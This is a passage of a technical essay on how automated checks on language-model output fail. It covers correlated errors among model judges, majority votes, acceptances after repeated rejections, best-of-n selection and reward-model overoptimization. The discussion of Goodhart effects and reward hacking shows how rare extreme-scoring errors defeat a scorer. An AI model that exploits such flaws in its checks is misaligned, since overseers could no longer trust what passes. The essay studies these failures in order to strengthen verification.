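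Some of the judges' errors probably come from ambiguous sentences, where the human majority is only one reasonable reading. But Kohli also looked at items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes there. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 2.0. Asking the judges to reason step by step before they answered made their errors more correlated. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers.

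Human annotators did better than the model judges. Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, though this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the errors of newer models may overlap more or less. Earlier studies that Gorbett and colleagues cite found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

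The number of effective votes is based on correlations between pairs of filters, which don't determine how often a whole panel fails at once, as Chen (2026) stresses in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. If three filters each miss half of all bad proposals, with no correlation between any two of them, all three may miss the same proposal a quarter of the time or never. Chen studied models that solve problems instead of judging answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times what a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. But on 130 graduate-level science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question.

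Iyengar reports the most direct measurement of how much the errors of accept-or-reject filters overlap. Eight model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six judges. The average judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more.

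Gupta and Joshi describe another kind of overlap, between different answers to the same problem. One study in their survey found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight such answers, though some of this may only reflect the problem's difficulty. These errors come in clusters, like the families of near-identical plans that the manager approves or vetoes together.

### When a majority vote lowers precision

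A majority vote can let through more bad proposals than a single judge would, but requiring every judge to accept a proposal cannot. When a large panel votes by majority, it almost always decides the way most judges lean, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose that 75% of all judges would accept a particular wrong answer. A single judge picked at random rejects it a quarter of the time, but a large panel almost never does. If only 5% of judges would accept an answer, a large panel will almost certainly reject it.

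Eckhardt and Lee had noticed the same thing with programs. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a particular input, adding more programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

The vote also amplifies support for right answers, so a rise in wrong acceptances doesn't settle whether it hurts. Let F₁ and T₁ be the shares of wrong and right answers that one judge accepts, and F_k and T_k the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. Iyengar proves that the vote lowers the precision ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are right) exactly when

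F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

that is, when it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than right ones.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are right. Of the wrong answers, 60% convince three-quarters of the judges and the rest convince only 5%, so one judge accepts 47% of wrong answers and a very large panel accepts 60% by voting. If 90% of the right answers convince every judge and the others convince none, one judge and the panel both accept 90% of right answers, and switching to the panel lowers precision from 56% to 50%. But if every right answer convinces 60% of the judges, one judge accepts 60% of right answers and the panel accepts all of them. Switching to the panel then raises precision from 46% to 53%, although the panel still accepts 60% of wrong answers.

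Both cases occurred in real data, though the harm was small. On MATH-500, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls. The vote accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%, and 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%. These changes meet the condition for harm. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved. The main drawback was eight wasted calls per answer.

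On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Presumably most wrong answers were accepted by fewer than half of the judges, so the majority usually rejected them.

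## Should an acceptance after many rejections be trusted less?

When Stroebl and colleagues had language models write programs until one passed the unit tests, the passing programs that took more attempts were more often wrong. They traced this to differences between tasks. Some tasks were easy for a given model and others were hard, and long runs of failures happened mostly on the hard ones. A rejection doesn't change the quality of the next program, because a random generator produces each draft independently, but it is evidence that the task is hard for that model.

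### What a run of rejections reveals

The same inference works when the proposer's quality is unknown. Suppose the manager reads plans from a drafting system that is new to her. The system has a 90% chance of being good, in which case 5% of its plans are bad, and a 10% chance of being poor, in which case 99% of its plans are bad. As before, she approves 2% of bad plans and half of good ones.

She rejects 52.4% of a good system's plans and 97.5% of a poor system's. Each rejection therefore multiplies the odds that the system is poor by 97.5/52.4, or about 1.86. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after k rejections they are

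(1/9) × 1.86^k

| Rejections so far | Chance that the system is poor | Chance that the next plan is bad, if she approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 71% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The last column lags behind the middle one because an approval is evidence that the system is good. After ten rejections, the chance that the system is poor is 98%, but she is about twenty times as likely to approve the next plan if it comes from a good system than if it comes from a poor one. If she approves it, the chance that the system is poor drops to 74%. About 80% of the plans she approves from a poor system are bad, which gives the 59% in the table. However many plans she rejects first, the chance that an approved plan is bad can't rise above that 80%.

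This doesn't contradict the earlier result that the bad share among accepted proposals doesn't depend on the number of proposals. At every attempt, the share is 0.2% for a good system and 80% for a poor one. As the rejections add up, she only learns which of the two figures applies.

The inference matters most to someone who keeps reading until a plan passes. If the manager reads one plan from each of many new systems, 0.7% of her approvals are bad. If she keeps reading until she has approved one plan from every system, 8% are bad. If she gives up on a system after five rejections, 1.3% are bad. She still approves a plan from 88% of the systems, and most of the ones she abandons are poor.

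### How the effect appeared in code

Besides HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues used MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, and again checked the passing programs against an extended set of tests. Each model wrote 50 programs per MBPP task. On HumanEval, the weakest model, Command Light, wrote 1,000 programs per task instead of the usual 200, because it often had no passing program with fewer.

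They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. They blamed a bug in the extended tests, but dropping those tasks probably made the problem look smaller.

Task difficulty was strongly bimodal, meaning that a language model usually solved a task either most of the time or hardly ever. To see what this implies, they built a simplified model with only two kinds of task, using values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model writes a correct program for these 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it writes a correct program for these 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones.

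With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time. The error rate is 42% for a program that passes after one rejection and 58% after two, and it approaches 63% with further rejections. It rises much faster than the manager's because she vetoes half of all good plans, so a veto is fairly weak evidence. These tests never reject a correct program, so every rejected program is wrong, and a single rejection multiplies the odds that the task is hard by almost seven.

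Wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse in ways the tests did not check. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow conventions for naming variables, commenting and line length, and the wrong programs broke them more often than the correct ones. Untidy code might therefore be a second warning sign, alongside a long run of rejections.

### Newer evidence from mathematics

The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the tasks were simple even then, so the study's percentages are out of date. Rao and colleagues tested the same idea in 2026 with mathematics problems and human experts. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times, and their filter compared the final answer with a reference answer. They then sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer.

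Three mathematicians with doctorates judged 100 accepted answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from. They judged 28% bad where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. With samples of this size, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be. The filter had already matched the final answers, so many of the bad ones presumably reached the right result by unsound reasoning.

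The two-attempt group leaves out every problem on which both answers passed, and those are mostly the easiest. The 28% is therefore not the error rate for answers accepted at the first attempt, and the real difference between early and late acceptances is probably larger than these figures suggest.

Rao and colleagues also had two language models judge 1,000 accepted answers per group. Both flagged more answers as bad in the groups that needed more attempts, but at most about half as many as the mathematicians did. In the hardest group, one model rated 24% of the answers bad and the other 13%. Checking late acceptances with a model judge might therefore show the right trend but badly underestimate the problem.

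The paper includes a proof that doesn't need two neat types of task. It assumes that the model's chance of solving a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the filter accepts every correct answer and a fixed share p of wrong ones. If exactly one of N answers passes, the expected chance that it is wrong always rises with N. Under these assumptions, the chance works out to

Np / (1 + Np)

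For a filter that misses 2% of wrong answers, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is 2% at the first attempt, 17% at the tenth and 50% at the fiftieth. It approaches 100% because the assumption allows for problems that the model has almost no chance of solving. In the manager's case it approaches only 80%, because even the poor drafting system writes one good plan in a hundred.

### When the count means little, or the opposite

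The number of rejections is informative only if something about the task or the proposer is uncertain. If the manager knows that a system is poor, an approval deserves the same 20% confidence whether it comes on the first plan or the hundredth. The precision ceiling, which assumes fixed rates, describes this case.

Rejections are also weaker evidence when the proposals resemble one another. Suppose the ten plans the manager rejected were near-copies with the same flaw. She has in effect rejected one plan, and if she approves a different one next, the chance that it is bad is about 1%, not 59%. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), a study of how to divide attempts among many problems, also warns that when attempts are correlated, each failure carries less information than a model of independent attempts assumes.

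A long run of rejections can even be a reason to trust an acceptance more. So far the filter has been equally strict on every task, but some tasks have much weaker tests than others. Suppose a model's program for any task has a 90% chance of being wrong. Half the tasks have weak tests that accept half of all wrong programs, and the other half have strict tests that accept 1%. All the tests accept every correct program. A program that passes on the first attempt is then wrong 70% of the time, because most early passes come from the weak tests. After ten rejections, the tests are almost certainly strict, and a program that passes is wrong only 9% of the time.

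Real data contain uncertainty about both task difficulty and test strictness. Stroebl and colleagues found many tasks with weak tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. Late acceptances were still worse overall, so differences in difficulty outweighed differences in strictness in their data. Strictness could easily matter more in a set of tasks with similar difficulty and very uneven tests.

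### How many attempts are worth making?

If a bad acceptance costs nothing, there is no reason to stop, because another attempt might succeed. But a program with a hidden bug is often worse than no program. Suppose that accepting a good proposal is worth 1, accepting a bad one costs C, and giving up is worth 0. Another attempt is worthwhile, ignoring the cost of making it, as long as the chance that an accepted proposal would be bad is below

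1 / (1 + C)

When that chance rises with every rejection, the best policy is to stop as soon as it crosses this line. If a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good (C = 1), the line is at 50%, and the manager should read up to ten plans from a new system. The limit falls to seven plans at C = 4 and six at C = 8. If a bad plan does more than about 150 times as much harm as a good one does good, she shouldn't read any, because even a plan she approves on the first try is too risky.

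Stroebl and colleagues measured the best limit on attempts directly from their HumanEval samples, with C set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. For each limit up to 200, they shuffled the order of the programs 1,000 times and averaged the reward from the first program to pass. The best limit was often below ten. At C = 4, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. In their two-type model, at C = 10, the best limit was zero for nearly every language model.

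These limits assume that computing time is free, so in practice they should be lower still. But the study doesn't establish what C is for any real use, and some models had much higher limits when C was low. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

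Giving up on a task makes more sense when the saved attempts can go to another task. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability c, the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is c(1 − c)^k. This is highest when c is 1/(k + 1), so a tenth attempt helps most on a task that the model solves one time in ten and very little on a hopeless one. Bae shows that the best fixed division of a budget therefore gives nothing to the hopeless tasks, yet at least 13 of the 221 papers in his survey give the hardest tasks the most attempts. Favoring the hardest tasks is nearly optimal when the budget is large relative to the difficulty, but on hard sets of problems it captured at most 13% of the possible gain.

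It is hard to tell in advance which tasks are hopeless. Without that information, Bae found no better method than trying the unsolved tasks in turn. Using past results from a related model raised the share of problems that a small model solved from 14% to 27% on one set of mathematics problems, with a perfect filter and an average of 16 attempts per problem.

A filter that accepts some wrong answers can nearly eliminate this advantage. When the filter accepted 5% of wrong answers, most of the hopeless tasks left the pool because a wrong answer had passed, and the gain on the same problems shrank from about 11 percentage points to less than one. Bae treats a wrong acceptance as worthless but not harmful. If it does harm, these figures understate the benefit of a policy that leaves hopeless tasks alone.

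Iyengar tested a policy that updates its estimates after each rejection and then moves on to the task and model with the best chance of a correct acceptance for the cost. On the CodeContests programming problems, it raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a plan fixed in advance. Most of that gain came from stopping at the first acceptance and using the saved budget on unsolved tasks. The gain was small partly because no model ever solved most of the problems. The policy also does not account for the risk that a wrong acceptance ends work on a task, and that risk grows with each rejection.

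### Do stronger models fool a filter more often, or less?

The proposer's ability also affects how far to trust an acceptance, but two of the papers seem to disagree about how. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more "false positives". Iyengar used the HumanEval samples they had released and reports that the false positive rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of their result.

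Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are bad, while Iyengar reports the miss rate p. The rank correlation between miss rate and ability was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

Both findings can be true because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. In the following example the miss rates are Iyengar's and the base rates are made up:

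| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs among all programs (b) | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong programs that the tests accept (p) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs among those accepted | 12% | 3% |

The tests miss the strong model's errors about twenty times as often as the weak model's, but the odds that a program it writes is wrong are 81 times lower, so its accepted programs are about a quarter as likely to be wrong. A strong model's errors are probably harder to catch because they are subtler. Its program may fail only on an empty list, while a weak model's may fail on every input.

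This advantage can disappear on a hard task. If the strong model gets a task wrong 90% of the time and the tests still miss 31% of its errors, 74% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% for a weak model that fails equally often. A strong model also solves most tasks quickly, so a few rejections are good evidence that a task is hard. These two effects may explain why the share of wrong programs rose so much faster for Llama 3.1 70B than for the Code Llama models.

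When the filter gives a score, the higher miss rate depends partly on where the user sets the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama 3.1 model, using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After he reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, that number fell to 9, about what chance would give.

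Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only safe course is to measure p again whenever the generator changes. In the example above, someone who measured p on the weak model's programs and then switched to the strong model would expect about 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, when the real figure would be 3%.

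## What changes when the highest-scoring proposal is chosen?

So far the manager has either kept every plan she approves or stopped at the first one. Now suppose a scoring model rates each plan in a batch, and she carries out only the highest-scoring one. With this method, called best-of-n, the earlier result that the number of proposals doesn't affect the mix no longer applies.

With a fixed threshold, each plan passes or fails regardless of the others. To win best-of-n, a plan has to outscore every other plan in the batch, so the effective threshold rises with n. The winner of 100 plans typically comes from about the top 1% of scores, and the winner of 10,000 from about the top 0.01%. As n grows, the outcome increasingly depends on how accurate the score is at the very top of its range, where testers will have seen the fewest examples.

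Iyengar derives an exact formula for this case too. Let H(y) be the share of all candidates that score below y. A correct candidate with score y beats the other N − 1 candidates with probability H(y)^(N − 1), so the chance that the winner is correct is

P_N = N(1 − b) E[H(Y)^(N − 1)]

where Y is the score of a randomly chosen correct candidate. As N grows, P_N approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. With a fixed bar, the limit was a/s, the share of correct candidates among *all* that pass.

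Choosing the top-scoring answer can have a higher or lower limit than choosing among accepted answers. Iyengar tried both methods with Weaver, which combines many weak judges into one score. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among the answers that model judges accepted. On the GPQA science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single call to a judge (46% to 49%).

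### Lucky scores and strange proposals

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Two of them, the regressional and extremal effects, can arise from selection alone, without anyone tampering with the measure or gaming it.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when a score is quality plus random noise. A plan with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also had luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed:

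expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest score among 1,000 plans averages 4.6, but the quality of the plan with that score averages only 2.3. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

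Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid the regressional effect. But in this simple form, its only harm is that the chosen plan turns out worse than its score suggested. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is still better than the highest-scoring of 100, whose quality averages 1.8. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually *fell* as scores rose, and concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

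*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when proposals with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary ones on which people saw the score work. The score may rely on a relationship that was only approximately right for ordinary proposals, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond its design limit.

Garrabrant illustrates the extremal effect with pairs of numbers, a proxy U and a goal V, that follow a normal distribution with a positive correlation, except that no pair can lie outside a circle around the origin. Suppose we sample k pairs and keep the one with the largest U. At first, increasing k raises both U and V. But the point on the circle with the largest U has V = 0, and the selected pair approaches that point as k grows without limit. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, the selected pair's V peaks at about 2.6 after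 roughly ten thousand samples. Halving that value would take more than a hundred billion samples, so an extremal effect can exist without mattering in practice.

### One freak in 10,000

The collapse comes much sooner if a few proposals get very high scores they don't deserve. Suppose the quality of ordinary plans follows a standard normal distribution and the scoring model rates them perfectly. But one plan in 10,000 scores 10 even though its quality is 0, the average for ordinary plans.

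| Plans in the batch (n) | Chance that the batch contains a freak | Expected quality of the top-scoring plan | The same without freaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | about 0 | 4.4 |

A freak wins whenever the batch contains one. The expected quality is therefore the figure in the last column times the chance that the batch has no freak, (1 − 1/10,000)^n. It peaks at around 900 plans, and by 100,000 the manager might as well pick a plan at random. If she watches only the winning score, she sees what looks like steady progress, because the average rises from 2.6 with 100 plans to 7.7 with 10,000.

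With a fixed bar, the number of plans makes no difference to the mix, but the height of the bar does:

| Lowest score that passes | Share of plans that pass | Freaks among those that pass | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.013% | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.010% | 99.7% | about 0 |

If the freaks count as the bad proposals, their miss rate p is 1 at every one of these bars. Raising the bar only lowers g, the chance that an ordinary plan passes, from 2.3% at a bar of 2 to 0.003% at a bar of 4. A stricter filter that uses the same flawed score can therefore let through a worse mix. (Chemists who rank huge libraries of molecules with docking software run into the same trouble with top-scoring artefacts.)

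A lot depends on how highly the rare misjudged plans score. If they scored 2.5 instead of 10, a bar of 3 would remove them all, and in a large batch some ordinary plan would nearly always beat them. So a score's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well it will work in best-of-n. One error in 10,000 is excellent by most standards, but it is enough to ruin the result if the error always gets the highest score.

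### When does raising the bar keep working?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens as the minimum score t for accepting a proposal rises without limit. A proposal's score is V + X, where V is its quality and X is an error independent of V. The outcome depends on the upper tails of V and X, meaning the probabilities F̄_V(t) and F̄_X(t) that each exceeds t when t is large.

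Selection eventually achieves nothing if V has a finite mean and the error satisfies two conditions as t grows:

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > t) / Pr(X > t) → 2

t^q F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) → 0 for some q > 1

Here X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of the error. Under the first condition, when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge by itself. Power laws and lognormal distributions behave like this. Under the second, extreme errors are far more common than extreme quality. Then

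E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

A proposal that scores above a very high threshold is on average no better than one picked at random. Its score is that high because of an enormous error, which can happen to a proposal of any quality.

The opposite result holds when the error has a very thin tail, so that

F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0

Normally distributed errors meet this condition, because each additional unit of error is less likely than the last. When errors meet it and quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average quality of the proposals that pass grows without limit as the bar rises.

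Some errors fall between the two cases, and neither result applies to them. For example, if quality is standard normal and the error is exponential with a mean of 1, the average quality of what passes levels off at 1.

Both results need the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this fails in practice. In their example, quality is standard normal and the score is exact, except that proposals of middling quality (between −1 and 1) get a normal error with a variance of 4. The error's tail is thin and the errors average zero at every level of quality, yet very high scores come almost entirely from lucky middling proposals. As the bar rises, average quality approaches 1, because the lucky proposals that score highest are at the top of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but in either case raising the bar eventually stops improving quality. The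 freaks are an even starker example, because their error is never more than 10.

To find out which case applies to real scores, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors. This is only weak reassurance, because if one text in 100,000 had an extreme score, a sample of 16,000 would most likely contain none.

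### Counting selection in bits

People sometimes measure the strength of selection in bits, where one bit means keeping half of the candidates. A filter that accepts a share s of proposals applies log₂(1/s) bits. In the example with freaks, a bar of 2 applies 5.5 bits and a bar of 4 applies 12.9.

This is a special case of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which a post by the AI company OpenAI uses to measure how much optimization has occurred. The divergence is the average, over selected items, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies each item's probability. A filter multiplies the probability of every acceptable item by 1/s, so the average is log(1/s).

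For best-of-n, give each candidate a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. The winner's percentile has density nu^(n − 1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

log n − (n − 1)/n

This assumes that no two proposals tie. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The best of 1,000 proposals comes to 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, slightly less than the 10 bits for a filter that accepts one proposal in 1,000. The difference arises because the winner isn't always in the top 0.1%, since about 37% of batches contain no proposal that good.

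Neither formula includes quality, so the bits measure only how strongly a manager selects, whatever her criterion. If she always picks the plan with the longest title out of 1,000, she also applies 8.5 bits, but her picks are no better on average than random ones unless long titles tend to go with good plans.

The amount of selection limits how much quality can improve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that if quality is normal with standard deviation σ, then K nats of selection can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1, this limit is 3.4 for the best of 1,000, and a perfect score achieves 3.2. But the amount of selection doesn't guarantee a minimum gain. Plans that pass the bar of 4 have an average quality of 1.0. If a perfect score passed the same share of plans, which is also 12.9 bits of selection, the average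 would be 3.9.

A small KL divergence isn't reassuring if the scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that a source can then raise its average score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the original source arbitrarily close to zero. It only has to produce outputs with enormous scores slightly more often.

Comparing methods by KL divergence is misleading. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the scores its outputs receive, needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true quality.

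### How soon do real scores fail?

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall. Collecting human judgments was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used one of these to pick the best of n answers, and then looked at the gold score of the winner. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

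R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. They chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The fall is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. If the peak came at 100 answers, the whole gain would be lost only at about five million, whereas the freaks eliminate it between 900 and 100,000 plans. The study used language models of the GPT-3 generation, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

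Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much faster declines with a small Llama model and an openly available reward model. They drew up to 512 answers per question and checked the highest-scoring one against the known solution. They also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicted these features poorly, the answer was probably unusual, and they could subtract a penalty from its score. They could also ignore the reward model's scores and pick the most typical answer.

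| Correct answers | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With the penalty, n = 512 | Most typical answer, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, although Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K answers. The improvement is good evidence for an extremal effect, since a penalty on unusual answers would do little against ordinary noise. On two of the sets, at n = 512, picking the most typical answer worked better without the reward model than with it. Stronger reward models may well remain useful at larger n.

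### A race between two tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the best explanation so far of why some scores fail and others don't. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The winner depends mostly on which group scores higher on average when there are few samples, but on which group has the heavier upper tail when there are many.

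Suppose that both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the group with the larger spread always wins in the end. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

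n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

A small change in the spread of scores can change n* enormously. Suppose correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average one point higher than wrong answers' scores. Then n* is about 260 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2.

Even when the scores of correct answers have the heavier tail, best-of-n improves more slowly than a perfect selector would. A perfect selector fails only when none of the n samples is correct, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. With normally distributed scores, the chance that best-of-n picks a wrong answer shrinks only as a power of n.

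Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score the answers that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. There were 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, which can make the highest-scoring answer more likely to be wrong as n grows. Accuracy fell with n in some settings, and rose slowly or levelled off in others. The variances are weaker evidence than the accuracy curves, because wrong answers with very low scores also increase the variance but are never chosen.

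When scores are heavy-tailed, choosing the highest-scoring proposal fails if the very high scores belong to errors, but the heavy tail is harmless if they belong to correct answers.

Khalaf and colleagues describe the same four patterns that Yano and colleagues find. As the number of proposals, n, grows, quality can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that quality under best-of-n never changes direction more than once, whatever the true measure of quality, which would make the best n easy to search for.

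As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that answers in the lower half by score are wrong, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are correct, those from there to the 99.99th are wrong, and the top 0.01% are correct. Best-of-n is then correct 49% of the time at n = 1, 90% at 10, 10% at 1,000 and almost always at 100,000. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the example with freaks. Someone who finds a peak at a small n should check that condition before trusting the peak.

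How far selection can go also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues consider a score trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. These cover at most 2M answers, and nothing distinguishes the rest from average. Let m be M times the share of possible answers that are relevant to the question at hand. They prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2m)})

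Once K reaches the logarithm, more selection cannot raise this limit. Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, n should grow roughly in proportion to m. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the data limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

In the experiments, smaller models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. The theorem limits what the best possible method can achieve, so it allows either a plateau or a fall. A careless choice of n can still do worse than the limit.

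### When selection makes a sample more informative

A manager might also use the winning plan to judge the system that wrote it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the best of 100 plans is often at least as good a guide to a system's ability as a random one, even though it was cherry-picked.

In the basic model, each observation is an unknown ability θ plus noise, and an evaluator sees only the highest of k observations. She knows k, so she can correct for the upward shift, but how much the highest value varies still matters to her. With normal noise, its standard deviation falls from 1 for a single draw to 0.83 for the better of two and 0.43 for the best of 100. With exponential noise, it rises from 1 to 1.28 for the best of 100. Gumbel noise is the boundary case, where selection shifts the observations without changing their spread. In general,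 the maximum is more informative than a random observation when the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel distribution.

One application is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. If a candidate's performance across subjects follows a normal distribution, and candidates know which subject suits them better, the examiners learn more about a candidate's ability than they would from a subject drawn at random.

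As k grows without limit, the evaluator learns θ exactly if the noise has an unbounded hazard rate. The hazard rate at a point is the density there divided by the probability of exceeding that point, f(x)/(1 − F(x)). Normal noise meets this condition. Logistic noise has a bounded hazard rate, so some uncertainty about θ always remains, although selection still helps.

A fixed bar has the opposite effect. If the noise is normal, the manager learns less about a system from a plan that has cleared a bar than from a random plan, and the higher the bar, the less she learns. Suppose two drafting systems write plans with an average quality of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 plans averages 2.5 for the weaker system and 3.5 for the stronger, so the difference between them is unchanged while the noise is smaller. But plans that clear a bar of 3 average 3.28 for the weaker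 system and 3.37 for the stronger, so they look much the same whichever system wrote them. The manager would learn far more by asking how many plans each system needed to get one past the bar.

The benefit of seeing the maximum depends on knowing k. If the manager mistakes the best of a million plans for a typical one, she will be impressed by almost any system. Di Tillio and colleagues warn that even honest uncertainty about k can do harm if it is large enough.

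Their model also assumes that the noise has a log-concave density, which excludes heavy tails and rare extreme errors. If one plan in 10,000 scores 10 regardless of which system wrote it, the best of 100,000 plans scores 10 for both systems, and the manager cannot tell the systems apart.

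## What changes when the proposer learns from rejections?

So far the manager's verdicts have had no effect on the drafting system. Now suppose the developer retrains the system after every batch on the plans the manager approved. The mix of plans then changes from one batch to the next.

### Training on what passed

The simplest model of this kind of learning is repeated reweighting. After each round, the system reproduces exactly the mix of plans that the manager has just approved. If a kind of plan has a starting share D(x) and she approves a fraction a(x) of it, then after t rounds its share is proportional to

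D(x) · a(x)^t

Suppose 50% of the first drafts are good, and the manager approves a random half of these. Another 49.99% are bad in ordinary ways, and she approves 2% of them. The last 0.01% have a tax mistake, and she approves them all.

| Rounds of training | Good plans | Ordinary bad plans | Plans with a tax mistake | Share of all plans she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.99% | 0.01% | 26% |
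| 1 | 96% | 3.8% | 0.04% | 48% |
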